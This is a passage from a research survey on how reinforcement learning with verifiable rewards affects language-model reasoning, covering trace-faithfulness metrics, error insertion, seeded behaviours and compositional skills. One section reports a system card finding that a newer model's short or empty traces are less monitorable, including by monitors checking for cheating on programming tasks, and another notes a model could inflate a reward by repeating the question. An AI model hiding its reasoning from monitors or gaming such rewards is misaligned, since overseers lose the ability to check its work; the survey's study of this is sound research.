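On tasks where a trace had seemed useless, accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. A low CIR therefore shows that the model's current traces help it little, but reasoning might still help if the model knew how to approach the task. Some of the gain may also come from methods the model learned from o3-mini's traces, since those methods could help even if it wrote less.

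The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either one generally raised both, but accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR, which shows that an answer can come to depend more on the trace without becoming more likely to be right. Because a model could raise its SR by repeating the question in its trace, the researchers also measured SR after removing paraphrases of the question. The scores still rose, so most of the conclusion held.

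### Changing the order of the steps instead

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that truncation and inserted errors change the information in the trace as well as the reasoning. For example, if one sentence states the answer, removing it can change the model's answer even if the model ignored all the other steps. An inserted error gives the model a false statement that it might simply copy. A large effect could therefore result from the lost or false information, which would make it weak evidence that the model follows the argument.

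Their alternative, Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs (CRoS), keeps every line of the trace and changes only the order. For a trace $s$ and final answer $a$, let $\ell(s)$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the model has read the question and the trace. The score compares this with the average over $M$ scrambled versions:

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)}).$$

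The researchers left out traces with fewer than four lines and used two scrambled versions of each remaining trace, choosing orders that differed substantially from the original. Suppose the answer is a single token with a log-probability of −0.1 after the original trace and −0.8 and −1.0 after the scrambled ones. The score is then 0.8, which means scrambling reduced the answer's probability from about 90% to 41%.

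Yu, Chen and colleagues supported their objection by inserting one sentence that revealed the answer and varying its position in otherwise unchanged traces. The truncation score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the inserted-mistake score from 0.36 to 0.54, and CRoS only from 0.07 to 0.12. But the scores use different scales, and in relative terms CRoS varied by a factor of 1.7, more than the 1.5 of the inserted-mistake score. A truncation score should also depend on where the answer appears, because that is what it measures. The experiment therefore shows that a single sentence can dominate a truncation score, but it is weaker evidence that scrambling solves the problem.

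Scrambling can also give misleading scores. A line such as "double that" means something different after a different line, so changing the order also changes the information. And if a model adds up three independent results, their order hardly matters, so the score would be low even if the answer depends on all three. CRoS calculates the probabilities with a frozen copy of the starting model. This keeps the reward stable during training, but a tester who wants to know whether an RL-trained model uses its trace should calculate the probabilities with the trained model.

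The researchers found better evidence for their objection when they used these scores as rewards. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, on two kinds of puzzle. When they added CIR to the reward, the traces averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 with the ordinary reward, and the share of steps that a judge model classified as informative fell from 52% to 31%. When they added CRoS instead, the traces averaged 1,762 tokens and 54% of steps were classified as informative.

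These results seem to contradict Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, who found that a CIR reward preserved accuracy and made traces more concrete. Part of the difference may come from what each study tested. Here, the CIR reward reduced accuracy mostly on kinds of puzzle not used in training. On the kinds used in training, the Gemma model with the CIR reward scored 32.5%, close to the 34.5% with the ordinary reward. On five other kinds, it scored 34.2%, compared with 41.8% with the ordinary reward.

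CRoS did best on those five kinds of puzzle, at 46.8%, but this advantage is uncertain. In a second test on the same kinds of puzzle, which estimated pass@1 from many samples, it led the ordinary reward by only 45.8% to 44.2%. Stronger dependence on the trace also had drawbacks, since the model trained with CRoS was more likely to follow misleading hints and less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

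### Resampling one sentence at a time

Truncation and scrambling treat the trace as a whole, so neither can say whether a particular check or change of plan mattered. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested single sentences by letting the model write something else in their place. They took a sentence from a trace and had the model continue 100 times from just after it. They then had it continue 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote a new sentence and everything that followed. From the second group they kept only the continuations whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original. The sentence's importance is the distance between the two distributions of final answers:

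$$\text{importance} = \sum_a P_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{without}}(a)}{P_{\text{with}}(a)}.$$

If 80% of the continuations with the sentence end in one answer and 20% in another, and the shares without it are 30% and 70%, the sentence's importance is 0.58. If the shares are the same with and without the sentence, its importance is 0.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit normally corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was initially on course to answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and continuations from that point were much more likely to end in 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after this sentence did not reveal the sentence's importance, because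 the model had chosen the calculation but not yet done it.

The two methods therefore rank sentences differently. Lines of calculation changed the forced answer most, because the answer first appears there. Under resampling, the most important sentences were those that set a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtrack. Once the model has written a plan to convert the number to decimal, it will almost always do the arithmetic, so replacing one line of arithmetic changes little. The resampling result supports the claim that backtracking can affect the answer, which counting backtracking phrases could not establish.

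The evidence comes from 20 traces on ten MATH problems, and mainly from one model, the 14B version of R1-Distill. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so the results apply to problems of middling difficulty. The choice makes sense, because no sentence can score above 0 if the model always reaches the same answer. The study also does not show that reinforcement learning made these sentences important, because R1-Distill learned from another model's traces and they did not run the resampling test on the model it started from. Testing this would require resampling traces from both the starting model and the RL-trained model. With an average of 144 sentences per trace, that takes about 14,400 continuations for each trace.

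A sentence can get a low importance score even when the behaviour it shows is essential. If the model would write "let me check" two sentences later anyway, removing the first check doesn't change the answer. A high score doesn't mean that a sentence helped, because one that leads the model into a mistake changes the answers just as much. The tester should report the change in accuracy along with the importance score.

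### Inserting an error

To test checking directly, a tester can put a mistake into a trace and see whether the model catches it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose problems that both models usually solve, and take one correct trace for each.
2. Make one step wrong and cut the trace immediately after it.
3. Let each model continue, and record whether it repairs the error or carries it through to its answer.
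4. Let each model also continue from the untouched traces, cut at the same places, and record how often it claims to find an error.

The second step removes the rest of the original trace because its correct results would contradict the error and might let the model recover the right answer by copying them. The error can be as small as a changed number. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) generally altered one number by up to 3 in traces that people had checked.

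Suppose that the starting model repairs the error on 40% of 200 problems and the RL-trained model on 55%. The difference is 15 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 25 points. The true error is probably somewhat smaller, since both models face the same problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) used 100 MATH problems to compare models before and after GRPO on traces with flawed reasoning. With that many problems, the standard error in this example would be 7 points, and the 15-point difference would only just stand out from the noise.

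The untouched traces show whether the model distinguishes wrong steps from right ones. Suppose the starting model claims to find an error in 5% of them and the RL-trained model in 20%. Training has then made the model 15 points more likely to object to a correct step, which equals its gain in repairs. It may just have learned to redo whatever it has written, which would repair more errors but lengthen its traces and sometimes replace correct work with mistakes. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 5%, the gain in repairs would be much better evidence that the model had learned to recognise errors.

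Any text a model did not write may also lower its accuracy. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) therefore uses seven interventions, including harmless ones, such as a paraphrase of the trace or one step from another model, and harmful ones, such as a wrong step. If a paraphrase lowers accuracy as much as the wrong step does, the unfamiliar wording is causing the drop, and the test reveals little about how the model handles errors.

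### Noticing the error or ignoring the trace

If a model gives the correct final answer after an error is inserted into its written reasoning, it may have detected the error, or it may never have relied on that reasoning. Both cases would count as repairs. RLVR could therefore raise the number of repairs without making models better at detecting errors, since after RLVR, some of the models studied by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues had answers that were already determined before they wrote any reasoning.

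To help separate these cases, the tester truncates each trace just before the inserted error and makes the model answer immediately. If the model already gives the correct answer, its later success does not show that it noticed the error. The table splits the 200 problems this way, with invented results that add up to the 40% and 55% above.

| Problems | Repaired by the starting model | Repaired by the RL-trained model |
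|---|---|---|
| 120 that neither model can answer at the cut | 36 (30%) | 39 (33%) |
| 80 that at least one model can already answer | 44 (55%) | 71 (89%) |
| All 200 | 80 (40%) | 110 (55%) |

Almost all of the improvement comes from problems that a model could solve without the rest of the trace. On the other 120 problems, the difference is 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 6. These results would not be good evidence that training improved error catching, even though the overall difference was three times its standard error.

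The tester should then read the continuations. A model that identifies the wrong step and recalculates it has clearly detected the error. One that continues with the right number without mentioning the wrong one is harder to classify, because it may have corrected the step silently or worked from the question all along. Reaching the answer early doesn't rule out detection, since a model might detect the error because it conflicts with that answer. A model that doesn't mention the error and gets the answer wrong may still have detected it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found signals of errors inside models that did not appear in their text.

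A model that relies on its trace but checks it well will often keep its answer after a mistake is inserted, so it scores low on inserted-mistake tests, as if it ignored the trace. It can raise its score by no longer correcting mistakes. When Yu, Chen and colleagues rewarded high scores of this kind in training, the share of traces with words such as "wait" or "actually" fell to 12%, compared with 18% under the ordinary reward.

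### Why a model's own errors are the better test

A model may catch an error that a tester inserts much more easily than one it makes itself. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, when they tried to teach self-correction without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four deliberate errors. For example, a step might add 9,872 and 86,380 and get 106,252. The next line would say "Ah! I made a mistake", and the one after would give the correct sum, 96,252. The models learned to write the last two lines but not the error.

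For the test, the researchers cut a solution right after its first error and let the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next line announced a mistake, and as corrected if the line after that was also right. Some errors came from the program that had made the training errors. The others came from a copy of each model that had learned only from correct solutions, so they were the kind of mistakes the model makes naturally. The table gives the percentages from the paper's text.

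| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | Recognised | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B, multiplication | Recognised | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | Recognised | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | Corrected | 99 | 40 |

The Qwen model corrected nearly every inserted multiplication error, but it recognised about twice as many natural errors as it corrected. A test that used only inserted errors would therefore overstate its ability to correct mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues write that when a model recognised an error but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the original mistake. But they also report that on multiplication, Qwen repeated the mistake in only 25% of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error. The fine-tuning raised accuracy only slightly, by less than 5 points on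 multiplication and about 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models.

The inserted errors were realistic in content but not in where they occurred. For multiplication, the researchers collected 100 natural errors from each model and ran their error program 10,000 times on the step where each one had occurred. The program reproduced at least 95% of them exactly. However, it inserts errors at random, mostly at steps that the model would have got right. If the model gives the correct sum a probability of 0.95 at such a step, the inserted error has a low probability, and the model will probably get the sum right on a second try. A natural error occurs where the model gives the wrong result a high probability. If that probability is 0.7, the model is unlikely to reject the result and will probably make the same mistake when it recalculates.

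Wu, Kapur and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why reinforcement learning is better at producing self-correction, because it trains a model on its own mistakes. The explanation is plausible, but they did not train any model with reinforcement learning, so their experiments don't test it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, tested RL-trained models on natural errors, though only in Korean, in which the models reason less well than in English. They trained three models with GRPO and gave each model 100 failed solutions to school arithmetic problems and 100 to competition problems. The models corrected only 2% to 29% of these solutions. Their accuracy had risen by only 0.2 to 3.4 points during training. Without the same test on the models before training, we can't tell whether GRPO changed the correction rates.

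Natural errors tend to occur on harder problems and at harder steps, so a low repair rate may partly reflect that difficulty. The repair rate also depends on which model made the errors. Suppose both models continue from the starting model's errors, and the starting model repairs 10% while the RL-trained model repairs 40%. The trained model may repair more only because it no longer makes those errors itself, which would make them as easy for it to detect as inserted ones. If it repairs only 10% of its own errors, training has made it better at calculating but not at catching the mistakes it still makes. The tester should therefore collect errors from both models and have each model continue from both sets.

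### Models with withheld or very short traces

Outside researchers can rarely run these tests on the strongest closed models. Truncation, scrambling and inserted errors all require the full trace and a way to make the model continue from an altered version of it. Developers often withhold the full trace, and a tester who sees only a summary would be altering text that the model never used. CIR and CRoS also require the probability of the answer, but users generally can't see a closed model's full output distribution. For this reason, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured SR by whether GPT-4o-mini's two answers matched, although they would have preferred to compare its probabilities.

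Developers can examine the traces of their own models, but the traces may not contain much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship model, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model is monitorable to the extent that a second model can work out from its trace what it did and why. In some tests, OpenAI added a hint to the task and asked the second model whether the hint had influenced the first model's answer. In others, OpenAI asked the second model which steps the first had taken on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the first had tried to cheat on a programming task.

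Averaged over these tests, Astra's traces were less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, which often leave out the evidence a monitor would need. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often. The gap narrowed for longer traces but remained in two tests, because the change to the task shifted Astra's answers while the reasons in its traces seemed unrelated to the change. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the monitor, so part of the gap could exist because it interprets its own style of writing more easily.

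The comparison is between two different models, so it does not show that reinforcement learning made the traces less informative. A short trace also does not prove that the model did little reasoning, since it can do some of it without writing it down. But a tester can't cut or scramble an empty trace, or insert an error into it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of the model concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their traces.

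## Controlling the training: seeded behaviours and tasks built from known skills

To show that reinforcement learning caused a behaviour or an ability, a researcher must know what the model could do before that training. Developers seldom publish their pretraining data, and a full corpus would be too large to search for every form of a behaviour such as backtracking. Altering a reasoning trace can show whether a check affects one answer, but not at which stage of training the model learned to check.

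Researchers have found two ways around this. They can add a behaviour to a model before reinforcement learning, or withhold it, and measure the effect. They can also invent skills that no pretraining data contains, teach the model each skill separately, and test whether reinforcement learning enables it to combine them.

### Seeding a behaviour

Gandhi and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning improved one model more than another. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown for 250 steps with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. Both models began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30, as verification and backtracking became common. Llama showed little of either behaviour throughout. This suggests that the behaviours helped Qwen improve, but the two models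 also differ in many other ways.

The researchers therefore trained Llama to use the behaviours before repeating the reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 puzzles using only the behaviours they specified, then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions. One set of solutions contained all four behaviours, another contained only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one of the others. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Llama on empty traces, on traces of placeholder text of matching length, and on solutions that showed all four behaviours but reached wrong answers.

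They also tried ordinary mathematical text in place of puzzles. A larger Qwen model sorted web pages by whether they contained the behaviours and rewrote the pages as questions with worked reasoning. This gave two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the behaviours and one with hardly any.

| Llama's training before reinforcement learning | Countdown accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
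| Solutions with all four behaviours | As good as Qwen's or better |
| The same behaviours, wrong answers only | The same as with correct answers |
| Empty traces | 30–35% |
| Placeholder text of matching length | 30–35% |
| Web mathematics rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen's |
| Web mathematics with few of the behaviours | Limited improvement |

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours cause the later improvement and matter more than correct answers. The experiments support the causal claim well for Countdown. The claim about correct answers needs some care, because a failed Countdown attempt can consist entirely of correct sums and sensible changes of approach, yet never reach the target. Llama may therefore have learned a sound search method from failed solutions, which is different from learning equally well from false reasoning.

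The placeholder text is also an imperfect control, since it lacks arithmetic as well as the four behaviours. Fine-tuning on it may even do harm, because Qwen stopped using the behaviours after training on empty traces. A better control would be plain step-by-step solutions of the same length, with no checking or changes of approach. The web text comes closer, because both sets contained real mathematics in the same format, but pages that show the behaviours may also explain the mathematics better in other ways. Every set of puzzle solutions with behaviours included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification alone would have been enough.

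The effect of reinforcement learning on a behaviour depended on which others the model had learned. When Llama had learned all four, training made backtracking and verification more frequent, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less frequent. But when the solutions it learned from paired backtracking with only subgoal setting or only backward chaining, the model kept using the second behaviour. A behaviour that becomes less frequent may therefore still be useful, but less so than the alternatives available to the model.

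### Repairing corrupted solutions

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) seeded errors instead of useful behaviours. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small model with public training data, and GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. To make the errors realistic, they read wrong answers from a preliminary GRPO run and found six common types: miscalculating, inventing a number, using the wrong operation, using a number in the wrong place, adding a step and leaving one out.

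A program then inserted one type of error into the first or last equation of a correct solution and recalculated everything that followed. For example, one correct solution multiplies 12 students by 3/2 to get 18, while the version with the wrong operation multiplies 12 by 3 and then by 2 to get 72. In some versions, the researchers corrupted only the reasoning or only the final answer. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the solutions, which gave 361 training sets including the clean one. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, then trained every copy with GRPO on the original problems.

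After fine-tuning alone, pass@2, the main measure, was 43.61% with clean solutions and averaged 13.80% when every solution was corrupted. After GRPO, it was about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst copy had been 43.57 points behind the clean one before GRPO and was 1.83 points behind afterwards.

Much shorter examples worked at least as well. The researchers fine-tuned more copies on 8 to 256 one-line additions, some correct and some with random numbers, such as 655 + 115 = 26.

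| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Pass@2 after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| All clean GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| 8 correct additions | 60.93% |
| 8 additions with random numbers | 69.30% |

False sums are unlikely to teach arithmetic better than true ones, so the 8-point difference between the last two rows probably comes from variation between small sets or training runs. However, 11 of the 12 sets of additions beat all 361 sets of full solutions, so the advantage of the short examples does not come from a single lucky run.

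Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn the form of a solution from fine-tuning and discover the reasoning through reinforcement learning. The evidence that fine-tuning teaches form is strong. Their checking program accepted only answers in an exact format, and the model trained with GRPO without prior fine-tuning wrote badly formatted traces. With one attempt per problem, it trailed the models fine-tuned on additions by up to 39 points. With 32 attempts, the gap was under 10 points and it solved 80.1% of problems, so it could evidently do most of the arithmetic but rarely presented it properly.

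The evidence that GRPO discovered the reasoning is weaker. OLMo-2-1B already solved 22% of the problems before any of this training, so training on the corrupted solutions may have hidden an ability that GRPO then uncovered. The researchers also graded only final answers, so their scores show that accuracy recovered but not that the written steps became sound.

Meaningless sums prepared OLMo for GSM8K, but meaningless placeholders did not prepare Llama for Countdown. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. A school arithmetic problem usually takes a few steps in a fixed order, and a model that has learned those steps only has to write them down. In Countdown, it has to try combinations and reject those that fail. A seeding experiment therefore shows what a model needs for one kind of task, which may differ from what it needs for another.

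### A task built from known skills

Seeding controls one behaviour but leaves the rest of the model's knowledge unknown. With invented skills, the researcher knows exactly what the model has learned. Suppose that a model has learned four operations on strings of letters, each one separately:

- $f$ reverses the string;
- $g$ repeats its last letter;
- $h$ moves its first letter to the end;
- $k$ changes every vowel to "o".

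Reinforcement learning then uses only problems of the form $f(g(x))$. For "cat", $g$ gives "catt" and $f$ gives "ttac". If the model afterwards solves $f(g(x))$ for new strings, it may have learned this one combination as if it were a fifth operation. A harder test is $h(k(h(x)))$, which is three levels deep and uses two operations that never appeared in the reinforcement learning. For "cat", the steps give "atc", "otc" and "tco". A model that succeeds here has learned something about combining operations in general.

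The tester should also measure how accurately the model performs each operation alone. If it gets $h$ and $k$ right 90% of the time, and combining them adds no difficulty, it should solve the three-step problem with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.73.$$

If a model solves only 10% of three-operation tasks before training and 70% afterwards, while its accuracy on single operations stays at 90%, it has become better at combining them. If its accuracy on single operations instead rose from 50% to 90%, the expected success rate on the combined tasks would rise from 12.5% to 73%, even if the model had not become better at combining operations.

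### Whether practice on single skills is enough

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. In the first stage, the model saw the definition of each string function and learned to predict its output. In the second, the researchers hid the definitions and gave only names such as func_16, so the model had to rely on what it had learned. In one example, the model has to apply func_16 to the string "tiheass", then apply func_2 to the result, and give the output.

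Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the researchers added two-function problems to the training, the model also improved on problems with more functions than any it had trained on. Fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions to combined problems did not have this effect. Given many attempts per problem, the starting model matched the RL-trained model on single functions and nearly matched it on pairs, but fell far behind on problems with three or more. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new abilities because they tested models on tasks the starting model already did well.

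A model that had learned to combine string functions also did better at Countdown than one that had not, provided it already had the basic skills for Countdown. This transfer is harder to explain by practice with particular functions, but the string problems may also have taught the model to keep track of intermediate results, which helps in almost any long calculation.

Other controlled experiments support parts of this account. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct samples helped early on, but the gains then levelled off. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills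 often scored above 69% on those skills but usually failed on problems that combined two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training only on those skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

*Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees with Yuan and colleagues about what the model needs beforehand. Its problems chain several calculations in an unfamiliar number system. The model could do each calculation alone, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five helped only if the model had already learned from worked examples with two. The length of the training problems may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which a model with no practice at chaining might sometimes get right. Such a model may never complete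 a chain of three, and so never earn a reward.

A model that solves longer problems may only have learned to continue a familiar pattern for more steps, rather than to combine skills in a new way. To distinguish these, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree. The expression $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ splits into two equal halves, while $a-(b-(c\times d))$ has the same four numbers but nests one calculation inside another. After reinforcement learning, the models solved puzzles whose trees had shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with trees that were deepest on the right. Two models with the same overall score could therefore have learned different sets of combinations.

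### How small gains multiply

As *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues, more reliable steps can produce new long solutions even if the model learns nothing about combining them. Over $n$ independent steps, raising the accuracy of each from $p$ to $p'$ multiplies the success rate by

$$\left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^n.$$

Raising the success rate of a single step from 90% to 95% is hardly noticeable, but it nearly triples the success rate over 20 steps, from 12% to 36%.

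The researchers tested this with four invented systems of calculation. In one, each item is three letters, and combining two items means adding their letters' positions in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after it. The product of the single-step accuracies also predicted success on the whole problem, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

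As in other coverage tests, the result depends on the number of attempts. In the paper's example, a model with 30% accuracy on each of five steps has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024.

Some of the correlation could also have come from a simpler change, such as the models learning the notation or the answer format, which would have raised the scores on single steps and on whole problems together. The average reward during training came from single-step problems and began near zero, so the models may have had to learn the notation or format first.

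These results seem to contradict those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned nothing about combining functions from training on single ones. In the invented systems, however, a longer problem repeats the same operation. An instruction-tuned model probably already knows how to work through a long expression one operation at a time, so it only needed to learn to do each operation reliably. Yuan and colleagues' model had to apply different hidden functions in a nested order, and it may not have known how to do that. If so, practice on single steps is enough when the model already knows how to combine them.

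Practice on single steps also made the Llama and Gemma models less accurate on some operations they had previously performed well, while the Qwen models mostly kept their accuracy. The reward is an average over all the problems, so training can increase it even while some skills get worse. This may partly explain the lost problems in the coverage tests.

### When the reward leads to the right steps

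Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out mathematically when a reward for the final answer alone can lead training to the right sequence of steps. In their simplified model, the language model already has a fixed set of skills and chooses one at each step. For each choice they define a task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{skill chosen})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{skill not chosen})}.$$

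The average update is proportional to $1 - 1/\rho$, so training makes a choice more likely if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If $\rho$ for the right choice is above 1 by a fixed margin at every step, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a solution twice as long needs about four times as many updates.

Such a margin exists when a partly correct solution is still more likely to succeed than a wholly wrong one. If the model has an 80% chance of recovering from each wrong choice, the right choice multiplies its chance of success by at least 1/0.8, or 1.25, however long the solution is.

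Some problems offer no such help. For instance, a model might have to learn which numbers to multiply together from a row of 20, each +1 or −1. If it wrongly includes or omits just one number, its answer is correct only half the time, no better than a guess. With a starting model that includes or omits each number at random, the margin is 1 in $2^{19}$, or about 1 in 500,000, so the reward gives almost no sign of which numbers to include.

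Training can also settle on a wrong method because of the starting model. In Barzilai and colleagues' example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checking program accepts 1, 1 after either prompt, but it accepts 2, 2 only after the prompt 1. Always writing 1 therefore succeeds every time, and always writing 2 succeeds half the time. Let $p$ be the starting model's probability of writing 1 at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability $p$, because the second digit also has to be 1. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$. The ratio for writing 1 is

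$$\rho = \frac{p}{(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1-p},$$

which is above 1 only if $p$ is above one third. A model that starts at $p = 0.5$ has a ratio of 2 and learns the perfect method. One that starts at $p = 0.2$ has a ratio of 0.5, so training makes the right digit rarer still, and the model ends up correct half the time.

The example shows how the same reward can improve one model's reasoning and worsen another's, which fits the difference between Llama and Qwen on Countdown. But the theory treats skills as fixed, so it can't describe a model that learns to calculate more reliably. It also assumes that the model keeps trying each problem until it succeeds, and counts only the updates, not the attempts. If a correct answer takes a million attempts to find, even a modest number of updates can require too much computation.

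### Controlling pretraining as well

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything their models learned by training them from scratch, with 100 million parameters each. A program generated arithmetic problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which others, then worded them as stories about zoos or schools. Since the correct intermediate values were known, the researchers could check the whole solution, and they counted a sample as correct only if each step and the final answer were right. This removes most of the doubt about whether correct answers were lucky, which is a problem for coverage tests on contest problems.

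The researchers pretrained the model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran GRPO separately at four difficulty levels. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever level they trained on. On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not reliably produce such gains.

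Zhang, Neubig and Yue use this to reconcile the studies of coverage. In their view, Yue and colleagues found only sharpening because contest mathematics and programming resemble the problems that pretraining already covered. They argue that new abilities appear when the training problems lie just beyond what the model can do reliably, which they call its edge of competence. They recommend selecting problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many. This explanation accounts for the pattern in their own data, but whether it also explains the contest results is uncertain, because nobody knows how thoroughly those models' pretraining covered each kind of problem.

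In a second experiment, they varied how much the model had seen of one type of story, which appeared in pretraining only in problems with two operations. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to that type of story. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. This resembles Gandhi and colleagues' result, since a small amount of the right material beforehand determined whether reinforcement learning worked. But if the share refers to tokens, 1% of 10 billion is still 100 million, so the amount was small only relative to the rest of the data.

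They also added mid-training, a stage of next-token training between pretraining and reinforcement learning that used problems near the edge of the model's competence. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The starting model in a comparison should therefore be the checkpoint after mid-training.

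### Whether small experiments predict large models

Controlled experiments are best at refuting general claims. One well-controlled counterexample, even in a tiny model, is enough to disprove the claim that reinforcement learning can never add anything to what the starting model can do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's results on the longest problems come close to such a counterexample, though, as usual, the starting model gets only a limited number of attempts. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the same thing happens in a large model trained on most of the public internet, or how much of that model's gain in score comes from new combinations of known skills.

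This control also depends partly on using small models. Misra and colleagues could try 361 mixtures of errors because each GRPO run took under three GPU-hours, whereas pretraining a large model several times to vary 1% of its data would take far too much compute. They also expect larger models to need fewer examples of the right format.

The tasks may be a bigger obstacle than the models' size. In the string problems, the prompt states which functions to apply and in what order, so the model only has to carry them out. In contest mathematics, much of the difficulty is working out which facts and methods to combine. Success on the string problems is therefore better evidence about execution than about planning. The difficulty of choosing what to combine may partly explain the failures in *OMEGA*, whose problems require the model to use two methods in one solution. Countdown and Qin and colleagues'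 graph task do test the choice of steps, but Countdown has only four operations and a few numbers, and the graph task has only 20 states.

*Composition-RL* (2026) tested combinations on larger models and less artificial problems. It joined existing problems into chains, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. The table shows accuracy on chains of three problems, averaged over eight attempts, for models trained on ordinary problems and models trained on chains of two.

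| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.27% | 69.39% |
| 8 billion | 46.42% | 73.73% |
| 14 billion | 70.09% | 80.35% |
| 30 billion | 58.49% | 78.38% |

The advantage of training on combinations thus extends to models 300 times the size of Zhang, Neubig and Yue's. But these prompts also state how the problems connect, and the second group had practised with such prompts, which could explain the gains. The models could also have become more reliable at each step. If the three problems in a chain were equally hard and independent, the 8-billion-parameter model's improvement would only require its accuracy on each to rise from about 77% to 90%. To separate these explanations, a tester could measure accuracy on each problem alone and add prompts with three unconnected problems. If training on chains raised scores on the unconnected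 problems just as much, the models would have become more reliable or more used to long prompts, but no better at combining results.

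## Measuring what changes inside the model

Controlled training quickly becomes too expensive for large models. But anyone who has a model's weights from before and after RLVR can compare the internals of the two versions without more training.

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. OLMo-2-1B, for example, has 16 layers, each of which produces 2,048 activations per token. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. The model converts the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token.

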